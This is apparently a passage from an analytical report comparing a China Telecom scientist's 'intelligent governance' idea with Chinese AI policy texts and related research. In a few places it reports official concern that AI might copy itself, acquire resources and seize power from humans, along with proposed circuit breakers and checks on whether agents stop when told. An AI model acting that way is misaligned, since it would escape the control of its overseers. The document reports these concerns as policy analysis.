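The survey Li co-signed sets conditions for high-stakes systems, such as minimum accuracy for each group of people and staff to take over uncertain cases. These conditions would suit a scam detector or a patrol drone, but China Telecom's public statements about its deployed systems mention little of the kind. In Switzerland Liu called for better risk testing throughout the life of an AI system, but in the same speech he gave accuracy figures without describing the errors. In Guangzhou Ke described five lines of defence, from the customer's internal network to the cloud. They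 protect AI agents and applications against attack, but they would not help a caller whom the detector had wrongly flagged. The company may test for such errors internally without publishing the results.

Zhang and colleagues list cybersecurity and data privacy among the main difficulties for low-altitude systems, along with crowded airspace and inconsistent regulations. In Zhangjiakou, a police dashboard that combined personal data and facial recognition on foreigners was left unsecured with nearly 12,000 entries, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter*. Nothing connects the system with China Telecom, but it shows how a tool that the authorities presumably regarded as serving public security can put the personal data of thousands of people at risk.

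There is little evidence that these systems improve public safety. GSMA praises Chinese operators for moving towards measurable results, but its example from China Telecom is an education platform that makes grading 70% more efficient, which has no bearing on crime or fires. A summit without a drone incident is also weak evidence, because most summits have none. Rescuers' use of the emergency video system is better evidence of practical value, although Ke gave no estimate of time or lives saved. The fire warnings would be easier to evaluate. China Telecom could compare how soon fire crews learn of a fire in similar districts with and without the system, and count how often the system sends crews to false alarms.

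## Is this Li's own idea or official Chinese policy language?

The substance of "intelligent governance" matches official Chinese policy. Both halves appear in Communist Party and government texts, and the State Council, China's cabinet, put them in a single document in August 2025. The date of Li's statement is unknown, so we can't tell whether he joined them earlier.

### The two halves in official texts

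The first half, safe and controllable AI, appears in official policy language. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held its first study session on AI since October 2018. Xi Jinping told its members to "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He asked for laws, ethical rules, monitoring of the technology, early warning of risks and emergency response. He also used "controllable" to describe a supply of chips and basic software that China makes itself. He discussed uses of AI in science and industry, and the official summary has no passage on using it to govern society.

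Three months later, a conference in Shanghai issued the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which is addressed to the world and published in full by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its ninth point is that public bodies should lead in "the application and governance of AI", give priority to reliable AI in services such as health care, education and transport, and regularly assess whether those systems are safe. The tenth point covers safety in general, including risk grading, testing and ways to trace misuse. The plan mentions smart cities but not policing or public order.

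The "AI Plus" opinions, which the State Council (2025) adopted on 21 August and published on 26 August, are the closest match to Li's idea. They set out how AI should spread through the economy and society by 2035. "Governance capacity" is one of six fields for action, and the State Council wants AI's role in public governance to grow significantly by 2027. In cities, it wants AI used in planning, daily operations, government paperwork and the supervision of bids for public contracts. In public safety, it wants AI used in workplace inspections, disaster prevention, early warning of threats to public security, and rescue. It also wants AI to help protect national security and to identify information and handle risks online.

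The same document has a section on the dangers of AI, which lists opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias, and repeats Xi's request for monitoring, warning and emergency response. The document therefore covers society, cities, public safety and AI safety, and its word "governance" includes both using AI and controlling it.

The account of Li's idea presents the two halves as equal, but the State Council places them differently. It includes governing with AI among the main fields of action and puts the safety of AI last in a list of eight supporting capabilities. List order is weak evidence of priorities, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also judge that China currently gives development more weight than risk, in both practice and rhetoric.

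Before August 2025, officials had also connected using AI to govern with keeping that AI under control. In September 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, which says AI systems in government departments and in areas affecting public safety should have efficient emergency controls. The State Council later asked for a "safe, steady, and orderly" introduction of AI into government work.

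Later official texts also link AI to governance. In November 2025 the Politburo held a session on controlling the internet. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), concluded that Xi seems to see AI more as an aid than a threat to the Party's control online. China's current five-year plan also includes using AI to raise governance capacity. An action plan of 17 July 2026 has less bearing on Li's idea because it extends another of the six AI Plus fields, global cooperation. Its eight areas include measures on data, computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

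### Did the survey borrow its three layers?

The three-part scheme in the survey Li co-signed is less similar to the one in the current version of the TC260 framework than it looks. The survey sorts AI governance into three layers, while the framework sorts risks into three categories.

TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of the internet and AI. Its framework isn't binding, but it guides later technical standards. Version 1.0 had two categories of risk, those inherent in the technology and those that arise in its application. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, added "derivative" risks, meaning the wider effects of mass adoption on areas such as jobs, energy and education, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. China Daily (2025) also reported the category as new. The text of version 1.0 has only the first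 two categories, although Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three to it.

Jiang and colleagues posted their survey in August 2025, eleven months after version 1.0 and about a month before version 2.0. The table shows where each text places four kinds of problem.

| Problem | Survey | Framework 1.0 | Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
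| Attacks, hallucination, opaque models | Intrinsic security | Inherent risk | Inherent risk |
| Misuse, such as deepfakes | Derivative security | Application risk | Application risk |
| Effects on jobs | Ethical security (at first "social ethics") | Application risk, under ethics | Derivative risk |
| Loss of human control | No section of its own | Application risk, under ethics | First in an appendix on trustworthy AI |

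The two schemes use "derivative" differently, so their categories can't be matched by name. In the survey, the word covers privacy leaks, bias and misuse, most of which TC260 would call inherent or application risks. Most of the risks TC260 calls derivative are in the survey's outermost layer.

The innermost layer does match closely. All four of its topics (attacks, robustness, hallucination and interpretability) were already in version 1.0's list of risks from models and algorithms. But these are standard research problems that almost any engineer would list.

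Chinese security researchers also used some of this vocabulary before the survey appeared. *AI Security*, a book chapter by Gu, Wang and colleagues dated January 2025, used "AI intrinsic security" for weaknesses in a system's data, software frameworks, algorithms, models and operation. Fang Binxing, who co-wrote the chapter, also contributed to Jia, Zhang and colleagues' *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (2025), which divides the risks of language models into intrinsic and application security. The survey and the framework could each have drawn on this shared vocabulary.

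Sheehan and Singer name Alibaba and Huawei among the organisations that version 2.0 acknowledges, and one of the survey's authors works at Alibaba. This shows that the groups behind the two documents had contacts in common, but not that either copied the other. It would be better evidence of a link if the full acknowledgements included China Telecom or TeleAI.

The survey also has no section on several of the state's concerns that Version 1.0 covers: foreign export restrictions on chips, threats to "ideological security", and "cognitive warfare" (the use of AI to spread propaganda and shape public opinion).

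The most important difference is that official guidance goes further on loss of control than the paper Li co-signed, even though "controllable" is half of the phrase that describes his idea. TC260 had already listed the danger that AI might copy itself, acquire outside resources and try to seize power from humans. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 added that humans should keep the final decision and proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

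### Ke's slogan and its relatives

Ke Ruiwen's formula of July 2026, "AI for 安全" and "安全 for AI", covers only security, so it is narrower than both the State Council's programme and Li's idea. It would not cover a city's use of AI to answer residents' complaints or plan bus routes, for example. Ke presented it as part of a plan to make China Telecom a "security-oriented enterprise" (安全型企业) during the current five-year plan.

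The same passage shows official language reaching a state-owned company. In the summary by 紫牛新闻, Ke said China Telecom would work with the industry to jointly assess and actively respond to the risks of AI applications, words the State Council had already used in its AI Plus opinions. Ke then said the company would promote the healthy and orderly development of AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction, which is Xi's wording from the Politburo session. There is good reason to infer borrowing here, unlike with the survey's layers, because whole phrases match and the official versions came first.

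The slogan has precedents in cybersecurity. Gu and colleagues' book had the same two parts about eighteen months before Ke's speech, with a chapter on AI for the security of cyberspace followed by one on the security of AI. Ke's principle of setting AI against AI was also in circulation. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, recommended it in a March interview with 中国电子报 (2026) and described security and innovation as two wings of one body.

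Wu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines by the symbiosis*, come closer to Li's idea. They work on industrial safety and emergency management at Central South University, and they propose three new university disciplines: one on the safety and security of AI systems, one on using AI to improve safety and security in other fields, and one on the new dangers that AI creates. Their examples of the second include forecasting floods, planning evacuation routes, and using cameras to detect workers who enter dangerous areas without helmets. This covers much of the public-safety work in Li's idea, but not ordinary administration, such as handling paperwork or settling disputes. Wu and colleagues also note that a national guide to postgraduate degrees included a field of intelligent safety and security in January 2024, so universities had begun to organise teaching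 around the subject by then.

The term "dual governance" also appears in education research. Huang Ronghuai's *智能技术与教育变革双重治理研究* (2026) pairs the governance of intelligent technology with the governance of change in education. Judging by the title, both the technology and the upheaval it causes in schools are things to be governed, whereas in the second half of Li's idea AI is the means of governing.

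One of Li's co-authors on the survey belongs to the Shanghai Collaborative Innovation Center for AI Social Governance. The centre's English name, like "intelligent governance", could mean either governing AI's effects on society or governing society with AI.

### What is distinctive in Li's version

Li's version differs from these mainly in its scope and name. The State Council covers both making AI safe and using it to govern, but under separate headings in a long policy document. Ke's slogan and Gu and colleagues' book each pair two ideas, and Wu and colleagues propose three, but all of these are limited to safety and security. The idea attributed to Li puts AI safety and the use of AI in general government under one short name. This helps explain an institute's work but adds no new policy.

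Vicinagearth security has a better claim to originality. Li was using the term in 2024 to bring the air, the ground and the water below into one field of engineering. In August 2025 the State Council asked for something similar-sounding, "integrated air-space-ground-sea dynamic perception", but for environmental protection and land planning. Chinese engineers also have many reasons to combine satellites, drones and sensors at sea. Li used his term before the State Council's document appeared, so he didn't take it from there, but this doesn't show that he influenced the document.

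### What outsiders have said

There is no known substantial outside commentary on Li's views of governance in Chinese or English. Chinese trade journals may contain reviews or interviews, but the published discussion relevant to him is about his employer and Chinese AI policy in general.

IMD, a Swiss business school, notes in an undated profile of China Telecom that the company has not publicly detailed "formal AI ethics guidelines or governance structures". It credits the company with investing in computing, staff training and partnerships with universities. The profile is not very careful, since it also reports that automated tools shortened troubleshooting by "around 0%". Its remark on ethics needs qualifying too, because China Telecom helped publish the September 2025 white paper on the security of AI agents, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

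Still, the white paper advises the whole industry and does not set rules for China Telecom itself. Company rules would specify who at China Telecom can stop a product, which customers or uses it refuses, and how a person can complain about a decision. Ke's promise that protection will follow the company's AI services wherever they go includes none of these details.

Criticism of Chinese corporate practice is mostly about incentives. Sheehan and Singer write that China's binding AI rules have been driven mainly by the control of politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. A company therefore has a stronger legal reason to filter its model's output than to test whether an agent stops when told to. That would fit the results of ForesightSafety Bench, in which models did well on familiar content risks and worse on newer ones, although the American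 models tested had the same weakness. Sheehan and Singer also found that China's standards were immature and that its system for evaluating advanced risks was behind that of the United States, though their comparison dates from October 2025 and may be out of date.

Writing from inside China, Wu and colleagues similarly complain that AI development has concentrated on innovation while safety and security lag behind. They have an interest in saying so, because they argue in the same paper for new university departments in their own field.

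### What a state company's scientist can say

Li works for China Telecom, which is state-owned. The State Council wants Party leadership throughout the AI Plus initiative and publicity to build a social consensus behind it. Almost any senior scientist at such a company would publicly support safe and controllable AI and its use in government, so if Li does, we learn little about whether he privately agrees.

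The survey's specific statements about drawbacks are more informative. On deepfakes, Jiang and colleagues warn that wider detection brings more false alarms, and that wrongly flagging genuine material can do harm in public safety, law and journalism. They want procedures for appeal. Elsewhere they name law enforcement among the fields where deciding who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes is becoming urgent. These points are directly relevant to China Telecom's products, and neither Ke's slogan nor the State Council's passage on public safety includes them.

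The passages name no Chinese agency or company, though, and cover only topics that officials also discuss. TC260 writes openly about discrimination, job disruption and AI that escapes control, so an engineer can raise these risks without appearing to dissent. Criticising a particular police system would be a much larger step. Li's known texts contain no such criticism, but given his position, that is not evidence that he approves of every use.
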